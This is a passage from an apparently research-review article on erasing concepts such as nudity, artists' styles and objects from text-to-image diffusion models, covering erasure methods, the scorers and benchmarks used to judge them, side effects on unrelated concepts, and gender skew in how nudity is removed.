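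This problem also has an exact solution, and the resulting embedding made the edited model draw nudes again. UCE had separated the word from the concept, but another input could still produce the concept. Gong and colleagues' method, RECE, finds and erases such embeddings over several rounds. On the I2P prompts, RECE reduced the number of exposed body parts detected to 66, compared with 186 for UCE and 646 for the original model.

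For broader targets, researchers also have to choose which words name the concept. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024) trained MACE against unsafe content with two word lists, one from MACE and one from earlier work with Ablating Concepts. More words do not necessarily help. When Li and colleagues, in their work on text and image erasure, gave ESD longer and longer lists of words for nudity, the benefit soon leveled off and image quality got worse.

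Separability is also a matter of degree. When Gandikota and colleagues raised ESD's strength $\eta$ from 1 to 10, the reduction in nudity rose from 83% to 92%, but the loss of accuracy on unrelated objects rose from 7% to 34%. At the higher strength, erasing only the word "nudity" also reduced the share of inappropriate images from I2P's hate prompts from 40% to 13%. That could mean that the model stores nudity and hate close together, that many of the hate images contained nudity, or that such a strong edit damages images in general. Whichever explanation is right, the edit did not isolate nudity. Researchers still assume separability in newer models. Flow-matching models predict the velocity at which noise should turn into an image, and *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes DVE, a method for these models that treats concepts as directions in that velocity.

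All methods that edit weights share the fourth assumption, because the edited model is the same for every user and purpose. A medical illustrator and a pornographer would both download a model with the same concepts erased.

### Images in place of names

Even in 2023, researchers did not always need a name to specify what to erase. Gandikota and colleagues erased "Starry Night" by running ESD on the painting itself instead of on model-generated images, and the model's rendering of Van Gogh's general style changed very little. Kumari and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase the prompts that triggered particular memorized images. For each image, they used the paraphrases that reproduced it most often as targets and those that did so least often as anchors. In both cases, each target was a specific picture, which is easier to define without a name than a category is.

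Li and colleagues' method, Co-Erasing, uses images for categories as well. The unedited model first generates pictures from a prompt such as "a photo of nudity". During training, a second cross-attention branch feeds these pictures into the model alongside the word. The word also helps select the relevant parts of each picture, which for "church" are the cross and the Gothic windows but not the trees. Training uses ESD's formula, with $c$ standing for the word and the picture together.

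To support this approach, Li and colleagues collected images that still showed nudity after erasure. In CLIP's embedding space, these images were closer to other generated images of nudity than to the word "nudity". This is weak evidence that words are the problem, because CLIP tends to place images closer to each other than to any text. The leveling-off with longer word lists is better evidence.

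TICoE, the method in *Beyond Text Prompts*, broadens the verbal description too. GPT-5 expands "church" into phrases such as "gothic church", "ancient stone church" and "church tower". Each training step uses a random mixture of their embeddings,

$$e_c = \sum_i w_i e_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_i w_i = 1,$$

so that the erasure covers the space between the phrases and not just the phrases themselves. TICoE adds features of generated church images at three sizes, which should help it tell the target from things with a similar shape. It then applies ESD's formula. The mixture makes sense if everything between two descriptions of a church is still a church. It is less clear what lies between "a bar fight" and "a burning village".

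Both methods use a name to produce their images, so they enrich the name more than they replace it. *VisualErase* moves further away from names. Its training data are pairs of images, one with the concept and an edited copy without it. In the copies, a painting in Van Gogh's style becomes a realistic picture of the same scene, Taylor Swift's face becomes an invented one, and a naked person gains clothes. If $z_t$ is the noisy version of the original and $r$ the edited copy, both in compressed form, the model learns to predict the noise $\hat\epsilon$ that satisfies

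$$z_t = \alpha_t r + \sigma_t\,\hat\epsilon$$

where $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the proportions of image and noise at step $t$. This is the noise that the model would have to remove from the noisy original to arrive at the edited copy. The model learns this prediction both with the original's prompt and with an empty one, so the erasure does not depend on any text.

The tests in *VisualErase* include TINA+, an attack that tries to recover the target concept without any text. It recovered Van Gogh's style from the unedited model in 76% of attempts, from an ESD model in 60% and from a MACE model in 72%, but never from a VisualErase model. The older methods, ESD and MACE, had cut the link between Van Gogh's name and his style but left most of the model's ability to paint like him intact.

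VisualErase, however, depends even more on having a substitute, because every training image needs an acceptable counterpart. The researchers used 1,000 pairs for Van Gogh, 50 for Swift and 109 for nudity, and kept only edits that removed the concept and preserved the rest of the picture. Choosing these edits requires knowing what each picture should look like without the concept.

### Anchors that the method chooses

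In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) studied how much the choice of anchor matters. They chose 25 ImageNet classes in five groups, such as dogs and vehicles, erased one class at a time and measured the effect on all the others. With the empty prompt as the anchor, erasure mostly damaged closely related classes. Erasing the English springer, a breed of dog, harmed other dog classes but did not affect most of the rest. Two exceptions were "bell cote" and "oboe", which the original model already drew poorly and which got worse whichever class the researchers erased.

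They then tried seven anchors for the same target. A synonym did the least damage to other classes but failed to erase the target. Unrelated anchors performed about as well as the empty prompt. The best anchors for preserving other classes were close relatives, such as another spaniel for the English springer or a moving van for the garbage truck.

Their method, AGE, finds such anchors automatically. In simplified form, with $a$ as the anchor and $\theta'$ as the edited weights, it solves

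$$\min_{\theta'}\max_{a}\Big[\big\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(c)-\epsilon_\theta(a)\big\|^2 + \lambda\big\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(a)-\epsilon_\theta(a)\big\|^2\Big]$$

The maximization selects the anchor, which can be a mixture of several concepts. Its first term is larger for an anchor that produces different images from the target, which rules out synonyms. Its second term is largest for the concept that the edit has disturbed most, which is likely to be a close relative of the target. The minimization then trains the model to draw the anchor in place of the target and to keep drawing the anchor correctly. $\lambda$ balances the two terms.

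AGE chooses the substitute for the user, but its formula has no term for whether the substitute is harmless. Replacing "garbage truck" with "moving van" is harmless, but a close relative of "stabbing" might be "shooting", and replacing one with the other would also preserve the model's other abilities very well. A developer could prevent this by removing violent concepts from the list of possible substitutes, but would need to decide in advance which concepts are violent.

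### From Van Gogh to a stereotype

Van Gogh's style meets the assumptions well. Its name refers to almost nothing else, and "painting" is a natural substitute. The style is separable enough that ESD-x can remove it with little effect on other artists' styles. A style isn't confined to one region of a picture, so MACE's masks seem less suited to it than to faces. MACE still got the best overall score in Lu and colleagues' comparison when they erased 100 artists. An artist who wants to opt out would also want the style gone in every context.

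A church is harder to erase, although it is one of the standard test concepts. When Gandikota and colleagues erased it with ESD, the recognition rate fell only from 73.8% to 54.2%. The crosses disappeared, but the buildings stayed. A possible reason is that much of a church is simply a building, which the model can draw without the word "church". Consistent with this, the parts that Co-Erasing selects for "church" are the cross and the windows. Parachutes similarly lost their ribs but kept their overall shape. Xie and colleagues' method, which learns from four real images of the target, handles abstract or entangled concepts badly, and they include "church" in this group along with "freedom".

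The best substitute for a church depends on why someone wants to remove it. Bui and colleagues' results support using a closely related concept, and their group of buildings includes monasteries. A classifier that treats churches and monasteries as separate classes would count replacing one with the other as a success, but a viewer might still see a church. Nobody has complained about churches in generated images, so we have no complaint to help us decide whether the erasure succeeded.

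Violence fits the assumptions less well, but existing methods can still reduce violent imagery. In Gandikota and colleagues' tests, classifiers flagged as inappropriate 43% of the images that the unedited model generated from I2P's violence prompts. Erasing "nudity" with ESD at normal strength lowered this to 37%, and erasing the twenty-item list from Safe Latent Diffusion lowered it to 24%. Safe Latent Diffusion itself lowered it to 14% at its strongest setting. A long enough description therefore captures part of what makes these images objectionable, even though they share no single look. Some newer methods represent such broad concepts with several prototypes instead of one embedding.

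A replacement for violence is harder to choose. An edited copy of a battle scene could show the soldiers standing still, show them shaking hands, or leave them out, and each choice would teach the model something different. People also often want images of violence, for example for a history lesson or a news illustration, and a developer who removes violence from the weights removes it for these uses too.

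A stereotype of a group fails in a different way, because often no single image contains it. If a model draws nearly all doctors as white men, each picture is unobjectionable, and the problem lies in the proportions. The word in the prompt is "doctor", which nobody wants to erase. Gandikota and colleagues recognized this and gave UCE a separate procedure for it. Instead of replacing "doctor", they add a weighted set of attributes to its embedding:

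$$v_i^* = W^{\text{old}}\big[c_i + \alpha_1a_1 + \dots + \alpha_pa_p\big]$$

The vectors $a_1$ to $a_p$ are the embeddings of attributes such as "white", "asian" and "black", and the numbers $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_p$ set their strengths. The procedure generates images, measures how often each attribute appears, and adjusts the strengths until each attribute's share is within five percentage points of its target. It then adds "doctor" to the list of concepts to preserve, so that later edits do not undo the change.

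Correcting how often a group appears in generated images requires a list of attributes, a way to recognize them in images and a decision about the right proportions. Ordinary erasure uses none of these. The correction also doesn't change how the images portray the group. Schramowski and colleagues used Safe Latent Diffusion to counteract the link between "japanese body" and nudity. The method steered the images away from nudity but left the association in the model's weights.

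## How tests decide that a concept is gone

Erasure experiments produce far more images than people can check. Testing the MACE method on the ten CIFAR-10 classes, for example, took 26,000 images. Researchers therefore use other neural networks, called scorers, to test whether the target concept is still there and the rest of the model still works. Scorers differ a lot in what they can recognize, and a method can look successful because the scorer missed something.

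### Scoring the erased concept

Researchers usually test for nudity with NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts and gives each a confidence score. An image counts as nude if any part on a chosen list scores above a threshold, though researchers disagree about which parts to list and where to set the threshold.

NudeNet also raises false alarms. In one test of a *VisualErase* model, it flagged 36 of 118 images, but a check for recognizable explicit anatomy found none. Armor, blurred patches and puppets can trigger it. In *TEA* (2026), NudeNet flagged 67.9% of one set of images from an unedited FLUX model, while LlavaGuard, a vision-language model trained to assess safety, rated only 11.5% of the same images unsafe. LlavaGuard can make mistakes too, so the true rate may be between the two. Changing the scorer does not always change which method performs best. When *CGCE* (2025) used GPT-4o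 mini as the judge, its own method still had the lowest unsafe rate on four of five benchmarks.

To test whether an object has been erased, many papers use a classifier that assigns each image to one of ImageNet's thousand classes. In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026), a church counts as present only if "church" is the classifier's top prediction. The test could therefore miss a church behind a car if the top prediction is the car.

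CLIP can score anything that has a name. Used as a classifier, it compares an image with a list of names and picks the closest, so the result depends on the list. It also provides the CLIP score, which measures how well an image $x$ matches a text $p$:

$$\mathrm{CLIPScore}(x,p) = 100\cdot\cos\big(E_{\text{image}}(x),\,E_{\text{text}}(p)\big)$$

$E_{\text{image}}$ and $E_{\text{text}}$ are CLIP's image and text encoders. The scorer can be closely related to the model it scores, so the two may share some errors. For example, *Beyond Text Prompts* checks objects with the version of CLIP that supplies Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder.

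Style is harder to score. *RealEra* (2024) computes the CLIP score between images and the erased artist's prompts, and treats a low score as success. But the score also falls if the edited model draws the wrong subject. Another common measure, LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), compares two images by how much their internal features differ in a neural network. Researchers apply it to the original and edited models' images for the same prompt, hoping for a large distance for the erased artist and a small one for other artists. A large distance shows that the picture changed, but not that the style is gone. Newer papers often use a classifier that recognizes 129 styles. *Robust Concept Erasure* counts a style as present if it is among the classifier's top ten predictions, which is a much stricter test of erasure than its rule for churches.

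The GIPHY celebrity detector recognizes only 2,300 faces. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* instead uses a vision-language model to name the person in the image. This removes the fixed list, but the test still works only for people the model can recognize.

### Did the scorers come first?

Researchers may have chosen the standard test concepts because they could already score them automatically. This explanation fits nudity, objects and celebrities well. NudeNet and the GIPHY detector both date from 2019, and ImageNet classifiers are older. MACE even used the GIPHY detector to select its celebrities.

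The availability of a detector explains the choice of artists' styles less well. Gandikota and colleagues recruited people to judge the styles of their five modern artists, and a later paper introduced the 129-style classifier. Fictional characters had no dedicated detector either, and *ScaleErasure* (2026) still scores the erasure of Pikachu and SpongeBob by CLIP similarity alone. Wei and colleagues trained their own detector for brand logos. Conversely, the Q16 classifier for inappropriate images was available when I2P appeared, but most researchers went on to test only nudity.

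An existing scorer therefore made a concept easier to adopt, but researchers sometimes managed without one, and having one didn't guarantee that the concept would catch on. Lacking a classifier is also less of an obstacle now. *Mosaic* (2026) gives a vision-language model the prompt, the new image and three reference pictures of the target, and asks whether the target is gone. This could work for any target that a few pictures can illustrate.

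### Scoring what should remain

Most papers check retention with captions from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The edited model generates an image for each of several thousand captions, and researchers compute the average CLIP score and the FID. For the FID, an image-recognition network called Inception turns every generated image and every reference photograph into a vector. With $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ as the mean and covariance of the generated images' vectors, and $\mu_r$ and $\Sigma_r$ as those of the photographs',

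$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu-\mu_r\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma+\Sigma_r-2(\Sigma\Sigma_r)^{1/2}\big)$$

FID compares the images only as a group. It does not measure whether any single image matches its prompt, and it can miss the loss of one concept among thousands of captions.

The other usual check is accuracy on unrelated classes, such as whether a classifier still recognizes generated parachutes after tench is erased. Some papers test close and distant concepts separately. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) measures changes to concepts from the target's domain and to images generated from 5,000 COCO captions. It uses CMMD, a newer alternative to FID that relies on CLIP instead of Inception.

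Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, found damage that FID and CLIP scores don't detect. After some methods had erased nudity, the prompt "a person" no longer produced a person. Erasing Van Gogh suppressed stars, and erasing tench suppressed fresh water. To measure this damage, they prompted for the harmless associated concept, such as "person", and checked whether CLIP matched the image to that word more closely than to 80 unrelated object names. Across targets and methods, their score correlated strongly with human counts ($r=0.905$).

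### EMMA: 206 concepts and 13 metrics

EMMA, by Wei and colleagues, tests Ablating Concepts, ESD, UCE, MACE and Forget-Me-Not on its five types of concept. Five of its metrics measure erasure, using prompts that contain the target's name, the name with a prefix ("cutecat"), a synonym, a short description or a long one. For "dog", one description begins "a loyal and energetic companion with a wagging tail". Two measure retention, one for randomly chosen concepts and one for concepts similar to the target. The other six are training time, generation time, computing budget, FID, gender bias and ethnicity bias.

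The next table gives the results for the 79 objects. The four middle columns show the percentage of images in which a classifier still found the target, and the last two show how often it found a concept that the model should have kept.

| Model | Name | Synonym | Short description | Long description | Random concepts kept | Similar concepts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unedited | 94.3 | 59.1 | 70.7 | 76.8 | 94.4 | 94.5 |
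| Ablating Concepts | 83.5 | 59.4 | 74.3 | 78.8 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| ESD | 10.3 | 17.9 | 32.4 | 38.3 | 87.8 | 74.6 |
| UCE | 17.4 | 19.9 | 22.0 | 26.2 | 93.4 | 86.0 |
| MACE | 1.4 | 9.5 | 23.6 | 29.5 | 91.6 | 79.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, unedited | 92.7 | 56.0 | 73.3 | 78.4 | 92.9 | 92.8 |
| Forget-Me-Not (on 2.1) | 94.2 | 58.2 | 74.1 | 78.8 | 75.0 | 80.3 |

Compared with the unedited model, MACE reduced the target's appearances by about 99% when the prompt named it but only 62% when the prompt was a long description. The target still appeared in 29.5% of images from long descriptions. MACE would have ranked well ahead of UCE in a test that used only names, although UCE did slightly better on both kinds of description. ESD, UCE and MACE also damaged concepts similar to the target more than random ones.

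The unedited model is an essential comparison for the other domains. Each cell below gives the percentage of images that show the target, first for prompts that name it and then for long descriptions.

| Domain | Unedited 1.4 | ESD | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 89.7 / 7.5 | 3.2 / 2.1 | 0.3 / 0.3 | 2.7 / 2.4 |
| Art styles | 67.8 / 10.9 | 1.7 / 4.5 | 4.7 / 6.0 | 3.6 / 6.9 |
| Unsafe content | 52.9 / 39.4 | 19.5 / 29.3 | 37.6 / 33.3 | 18.6 / 34.5 |
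| Brand logos | 42.7 / 15.8 | 9.9 / 10.8 | 6.4 / 11.5 | 10.2 / 10.5 |

The unedited model rarely generated the right celebrity from a description without a name, so MACE's apparent success at preventing celebrities from appearing for such prompts came where there was little to erase. Descriptions of unsafe content often produced unsafe images in the unedited model. MACE reduced unsafe images from 52.9% to 18.6% for prompts that named the category, but only from 39.4% to 34.5% for long descriptions.

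Side effects were worst for art styles. The classifier recognized 67.5% of randomly chosen styles in the unedited model's images, but only 31.3% after an ESD erasure. For styles similar to the erased one, recognition fell from 68.7% to 20.0%. After a MACE erasure, the classifier still recognized 62.4% of random styles and 58.1% of similar ones. Gandikota and colleagues had reported that ESD interfered minimally with other artists' styles, based on example images and a user study, so the conclusion depends heavily on how researchers check.

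FID would not have shown this damage. In the same experiments, ESD improved the FID score from 111.1 to 86.4. One possible reason is that EMMA compares all images with COCO photographs, so a model that produces fewer paintings and more photographs scores better.

The timing results are harder to interpret. Generating an image took about 2.5 seconds with the unedited model and between 4 and 20 seconds after erasure. The slowdown is surprising for methods that mainly change existing weights, and it may reflect the code used to run them. Training took from 30 seconds to more than an hour per concept.

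To measure bias, Wei and colleagues compare images for a neutral prompt, such as "a person", with images for prompts that specify a group:

$$B_a = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\mathrm{sim}(n_i,r_i)-\mathrm{sim}(n_i,a_i)\big]$$

Here $n_i$ is an image from the neutral prompt, $r_i$ is one from the prompt for the reference group (men or White people), and $a_i$ is one from the prompt for women, Black people or Asian people. A positive result means that images of "a person" look more like images of the reference group.

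When similarity was measured with CLIP, the unedited model's gender bias was 0.005. ESD raised it to between 0.007 and 0.014, depending on the domain of the erased concepts. Wei and colleagues write that ESD consistently amplified ethnic bias too, but in their CLIP results the bias against Black people fell from 0.031 to between 0.024 and 0.028, and the bias against Asian people fell or stayed at 0.021. UCE and MACE gave mixed results. Forget-Me-Not reduced all three biases, but it started from version 2.1, which was more biased. Most of these changes are a few thousandths on a similarity scale, and it is unclear whether a viewer would notice them.

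### EraseEval: a survey and a stricter score

*Erasing with Precision* surveyed how 20 earlier studies measured success, then designed its own test, EraseEval. Eight of the studies computed CLIP similarity between the text and the edited model's images, and seven used a ready-made classifier. To measure retention, eight computed FID on COCO and six computed CLIP scores on the same dataset. Seven used LPIPS, but only for styles. Two measured resistance to deliberate attacks, and five used a metric that no other surveyed study used. This variety is another reason results from different papers are hard to compare.

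EraseEval combines four numbers between 0 and 1:

$$M = \sqrt[4]{M_1M_2M_3M_4}$$

$M_1$ uses a prompt that names the target. A language model captions the images that the original and edited models produce, and the score is the similarity of the two captions, or zero if the target still appears. This gives credit to a model that replaces Elon Musk with another man and leaves the rest of the scene unchanged. $M_2$ compares the two models' images directly, using prompts that evoke the target without naming it, and also gives zero if the target appears. $M_3$ and $M_4$ measure how much CLIP score and CMMD on COCO captions have worsened. The formula multiplies the numbers, so a method that fails completely on one of them gets zero overall.

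The test covered 11 methods and 18 concepts. On objects, ten of the methods scored at least 0.96 on $M_3$, and most of them were also close to 1 on $M_4$. The exception, SDD, had badly damaged the model. CLIP score and FID-like measures can therefore detect a badly damaged model, but they barely distinguish between the other ten methods.

The choice of objects made a much larger difference. ESD scored about 0.97 on $M_1$ for tench, gas pumps and golf balls, which all come from Imagenette. It scored zero for cats, dogs and frogs, because the target was still recognizable in every image. UCE scored 0.97 for cats and frogs but 0.19 for dogs. *Erasing with Precision* concludes that success on Imagenette is weak evidence of a method's strength, which is a problem for the many papers that rely on that dataset.

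For styles, the methods did well on $M_1$ but poorly on $M_2$. Seven of the 11 scored zero on $M_2$ for Van Gogh, so his style returned whenever a prompt evoked it. In EMMA, by contrast, styles rarely returned from descriptions, probably because the prompts were different. EraseEval generally keeps only prompts that made the original model draw the target, whereas EMMA keeps all its descriptions, most of which did not make even the unedited model draw the target.

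The results for Greg Rutkowski, a working illustrator, were much better, with $M_2$ scores from 0.55 to 0.92. This supports the earlier point that Van Gogh's fame makes his style harder to erase. The scores are rough because EraseEval generated only five images per prompt.

### Damage to similar concepts

EraseBench, the benchmark in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, focuses on the concepts that erasing a target is most likely to damage. It groups more than 100 concepts by how they relate to a target: they may look similar (cat and tiger), be artists with similar styles, belong to the same broader category (goldfish and guppy), or usually appear together (sun and moon). The table shows how often, in percent, CLIP recognized the erased target and its related concepts. Receler and AdvUnlearn are erasure methods that train against prompts designed to defeat the erasure.

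| Model | Target object | Similar objects | Target artist | Similar artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited 1.4 | 86.5 | 85.0 | 72.3 | 69.0 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 65.9 | 15.1 | 40.3 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 82.7 | 21.1 | 61.0 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 66.4 | 20.2 | 49.2 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 65.4 | 8.7 | 22.8 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 64.3 | 14.5 | 27.4 |

Receler removed its targets most thoroughly, but it also removed two thirds of the recognizable neighboring styles. UCE preserved the neighbors best and left many target objects in place.

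Even UCE, which scores well on retention, does some damage that the score doesn't measure, because CLIP can still recognize a tiger with misshapen legs. After UCE erased "cat", images of similar animals scored 72.4 for freedom from visual artifacts, down from 87.7 before the edit, as rated by a model trained on human feedback. Eleven people who compared pairs of images also preferred the quality of those from the unedited model. Adding tigers and panthers to the list of concepts to preserve reduced the damage, but parts of the erased cat then began to return.

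### Damage to colors, counting and position

Erasure can also worsen a model's output on prompts that have nothing to do with the target. In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) removed nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 16 methods, one of them in two variants. They then tested prompts such as "a green banana and a brown dog", which require the model to give each object the right color, and prompts that involve counting and spatial relations. The first row of the table gives the percentage of 200 nudity-related I2P prompts on which the erasure succeeded. The last three rows are scores from 0 to 1.

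| Measure | Unedited | UCE | ESD | MACE | AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity removed (%) | 0 | 93.5 | 93.0 | 89.5 | 100 |
| FID (lower is better) | 17.87 | 18.24 | 17.96 | 18.82 | 18.48 |
| Correct colors | 0.357 | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.263 | 0.171 |
| Counting | 0.449 | 0.430 | 0.405 | 0.358 | 0.225 |
| Position in the picture | 0.117 | 0.092 | 0.086 | 0.056 | 0.052 |

AdvUnlearn removed nudity from every test image and hardly changed FID, but the model lost about half of its ability to match colors and count. On average, the 17 edited models lost 29% of the color score, 23% of the counting score and 41% of the position score. Three models that had nearly collapsed raise these average losses, and FID did detect the two worst.

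Tests with one object at a time also miss much of the damage. In a second benchmark, ESD lowered the success rate only from 92.5% to 90.3% for single objects, but from 35.1% to 24.0% for pairs.

Komaei Koma and colleagues describe a trade-off between thorough erasure and composition, but it isn't strict. The method ACE removed 99.5% of the nudity and left the average composition score unchanged, although its position score fell by 31%. In the second benchmark, the unedited model placed objects correctly in only 3.3% of cases, so a large percentage loss in position score can amount to only a few images. Stable Diffusion 1.4 is a poor model for studying harms that depend on how things are arranged, because it often cannot produce the arrangement.

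### Avoided or gone

All the tests so far rely on the images a model produces from ordinary prompts. But a model can stop drawing a concept without losing the ability to draw it, and researchers can often recover concepts that counted as erased under such tests.

In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu and colleagues distinguish two ways an erasure might work. In *avoidance*, the edit breaks the link between the prompt and the concept, so the model draws something else but can still generate the concept from other inputs. In *removal*, the model becomes unlikely to generate the concept from any input. These are hard to tell apart with an ordinary test. A diffusion model draws a coherent picture even for a string of random letters, so if a prompt for a dog produces a coherent picture without one, that is only weak evidence that the model can no longer generate dogs.

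One clue to whether a concept is gone is what the model draws in its place. Lu and colleagues erased concepts with increasing strength and tracked how the images changed. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to become worse at drawing the target concept, usually led to one consistent substitute. They expected this from removal, because the prompt still guides the model toward the target and it draws the nearest thing it can. ESD produced a variety of images, much like a model without a prompt, which suggests avoidance. Their other tests mostly supported this division, but several methods, including MACE, looked like removal on one test and avoidance on another.

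Removal damaged unrelated concepts more than avoidance did. Gradient ascent, a drastic form of removal, preserved far fewer of them than ESD. Avoidance may be enough for a company that controls how people use its model, but it is less reassuring when anyone can download the weights. Lu and colleagues say that verbs, relationships and abstract ideas such as violence were beyond their scope. They also note that the ideal result is often unclear, for example whether erasing Van Gogh should affect the related style of Edvard Munch.

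In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) used the model's internal activity to test whether a concept was gone. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break this activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They identified features that responded less strongly to the target concept after erasure, then tested whether restoring part of that response would bring the concept back. They kept the weights and the prompt the same and used randomly chosen features as a control.

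The audit covered 13 concepts and six methods. Of the 78 combinations, 67 had enough usable images. In 40 of these, a detector found the target at least 20 percentage points more often than with the random features. Those 40 included 26 of the 28 combinations for objects and nudity, but only 14 of the 39 for styles and copyrighted content.

Shi and colleagues call these results exploratory, and the total of 40 is generous because it counts a combination if either of two settings worked on the same test images. Separately, one setting worked in 22 cases and the other in 37. They also ran a new test, with the procedure fixed in advance, on a model from which UCE had erased cats. The detector found a cat in 7 of 48 images, compared with none for the random features. The difference was real but smaller than the 20 points the audit required. The restored signal also came from the original model,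 so a returning cat shows that the edited model can still respond to information about cats, but not how much of that information it had kept.

The audit also exposed a weakness in the detectors. In four of the combinations for "bicycle", repeated bicycle frames filled the picture and displaced the person in the prompt, but the detector counted them as successes. In a sample from the cat experiment, human raters found a recognizable cat in the requested scene in 10 of 20 images, versus 1 of 20 for the control. Some other images contained patches of cat fur but no cat.

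## Whether nudity, style and objects are themselves well defined

Even a perfect scorer needs a definition of what a concept includes. Nudity, artists' styles and everyday objects have unclear boundaries, though researchers treat them as easier targets than concepts like violence. Some tests count bare feet as nudity. A starry sky may or may not be part of Van Gogh's style, and a model can keep drawing cars after someone erases "vehicle".

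### Which body parts count

Researchers who use NudeNet differ in the body parts they count and the thresholds they set. Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, count four parts on I2P, while *Beyond Text Prompts* counts nine. Gong and colleagues use two thresholds in one paper, a higher one for counting body parts on I2P and a lower one for testing attacks.

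| Test | Parts that count as nudity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues, I2P | Breasts and genitalia of both sexes, buttocks, feet, bellies, armpits | 0.6 |
| *Beyond Text Prompts* | The same eight, plus the anus | 0.6 |
| Lee and colleagues, I2P | Breasts and genitalia of both sexes | 0.45 |
| Lee and colleagues, other prompt sets | The same four, plus buttocks and the anus | 0.45 |

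Which body parts count as nudity affects how complete an erasure looks. In Gong and colleagues' test, NudeNet found 646 exposed parts in the unedited model's images, 342 of them feet, bellies or armpits. After erasure with ESD, 121 exposed parts remained, 88 of them feet, bellies or armpits. ESD therefore removed 81% of the nudity if all eight parts count, and 89% if only breasts and genitalia do. The six erasure methods in the test rank in the same order under both counts.

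When the list of body parts that define nudity is long, more harmless pictures count as nude. *Beyond Text Prompts* presents yoga and showering as harmless scenes that its method preserves while erasing nudity. But by its list of body parts, a fully dressed person doing yoga barefoot counts as nude. One of its prompts, for a fashion portrait of a woman in designer clothes, appears in both the examples for nudity and the harmless prompts for "camera".

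Using the same parts and threshold doesn't make results comparable. Dai, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery*, also count eight parts at a threshold of 0.6. They list 751 detections for the unedited model and 55 for ESD, whereas Gong and colleagues found 646 and 121. Chance may explain some of the gap because each prompt produces only one image. The two ESD models may also have come from different training runs.

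Lee and colleagues suggest that nudity is more abstract than a style or an object because it often emerges from a combination of cues, such as posture and the amount of visible skin. They support this with tests of Diff-QuickFix, an earlier method that edits only the first layer of the text encoder. It erased styles and objects with little damage to the rest of the model. When it erased nudity, the share of nude images on a subset of I2P fell from 24.8% to 7.1%, but the CLIP score, which measures how well images match ordinary captions, also fell from 0.310 to 0.273. A more aggressive variant cut nudity to 0.75% and the CLIP score to 0.187. Both edits change the same layer, so the results may be due more to that layer than to nudity in general.

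### Women's bodies and men's

Gong and colleagues also counted female and male body parts separately, including only breasts and genitalia. The table adds the share of each that the methods removed. Selective Amnesia is an erasure method based on continual learning.

| Model | Female parts | Male parts | Female parts removed | Male parts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unedited | 204 | 56 | | |
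| ESD | 15 | 13 | 93% | 77% |
| UCE | 37 | 27 | 82% | 52% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 77 | 37 | 62% | 34% |
| Ablating Concepts | 7 | 19 | 97% | 66% |
| RECE | 8 | 10 | 96% | 82% |
| Selective Amnesia | 48 | 4 | 76% | 93% |

Five of the six methods removed a larger share of female nudity than of male nudity. To find out why, Gong and colleagues generated 60 images from the unedited model with the single word "nudity" as the prompt. NudeNet detected 89 female body parts and one male body part in these images, which shows that the model associates the word almost exclusively with naked women.

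This matters because most of these methods learn what to erase from the concept's name. ESD trains on images that the model begins to draw for the prompt "nudity". If nearly all of these images show women, training barely changes how the model draws naked men. RECE searches for other embeddings that bring nudity back, but it defines success as reproducing what the word "nudity" produced before erasure, so it has the same bias. The I2P prompts, which come from real users, produced fewer than four female body parts for every male one. The word "nudity" therefore produces a much narrower range of images than the prompts that erasure is supposed to make safe.

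Bare chests, which many people would not call nudity, make up 46 of the 56 male parts in the count, but the pattern also appears for genitalia alone. Ablating Concepts reduced detections of female genitalia from 21 to 1 and left those of male genitalia at 10. False alarms may also contribute, since a detector that mistakes a piece of armor for a body part will keep doing so however good the erasure is. These numbers are small, and Selective Amnesia shows the opposite pattern, which Gong and colleagues do not explain. The name is probably a large part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it.

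A developer can describe the target more fully, as Lee and colleagues do by erasing nine terms, among them "topless", "male genitalia" and "penis". One variant of their method also needs a direction that represents nudity, which they compute by subtracting the embeddings of prompts without the concept from those of prompts with it. Their example pair is "woman in the apartment" and "naked woman in the apartment", which again describes a woman. Their main results combine both sexes, so they don't show whether the longer list made the erasure more even between them.

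### Nude art and medical images

Not every picture of a naked body is pornographic, and people disagree about which ones are. Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024), in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, quote a dictionary that defines pornography by its maker's intention to arouse, which no one can determine with certainty from the image. They add that some artists deliberately make work that falls between art and pornography, and that scholars disagree about whether a work can be both.

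Their experiment shows that classifiers handle the distinction poorly. They tested three classifiers that label a whole image safe or unsafe, using 143 contemporary artworks that social media platforms had removed, 3,173 nudes from WikiArt and 3,043 pornographic images from Reddit. An organization that campaigns against art censorship supplied the removed works.

| Classifier | Censored art flagged | WikiArt nudes flagged | Pornography flagged |
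|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 34.7% | 8.0% | 95.8% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 47.9% | 35.8% | 94.7% |
| Private Detector | 21.5% | 7.4% | 72.2% |

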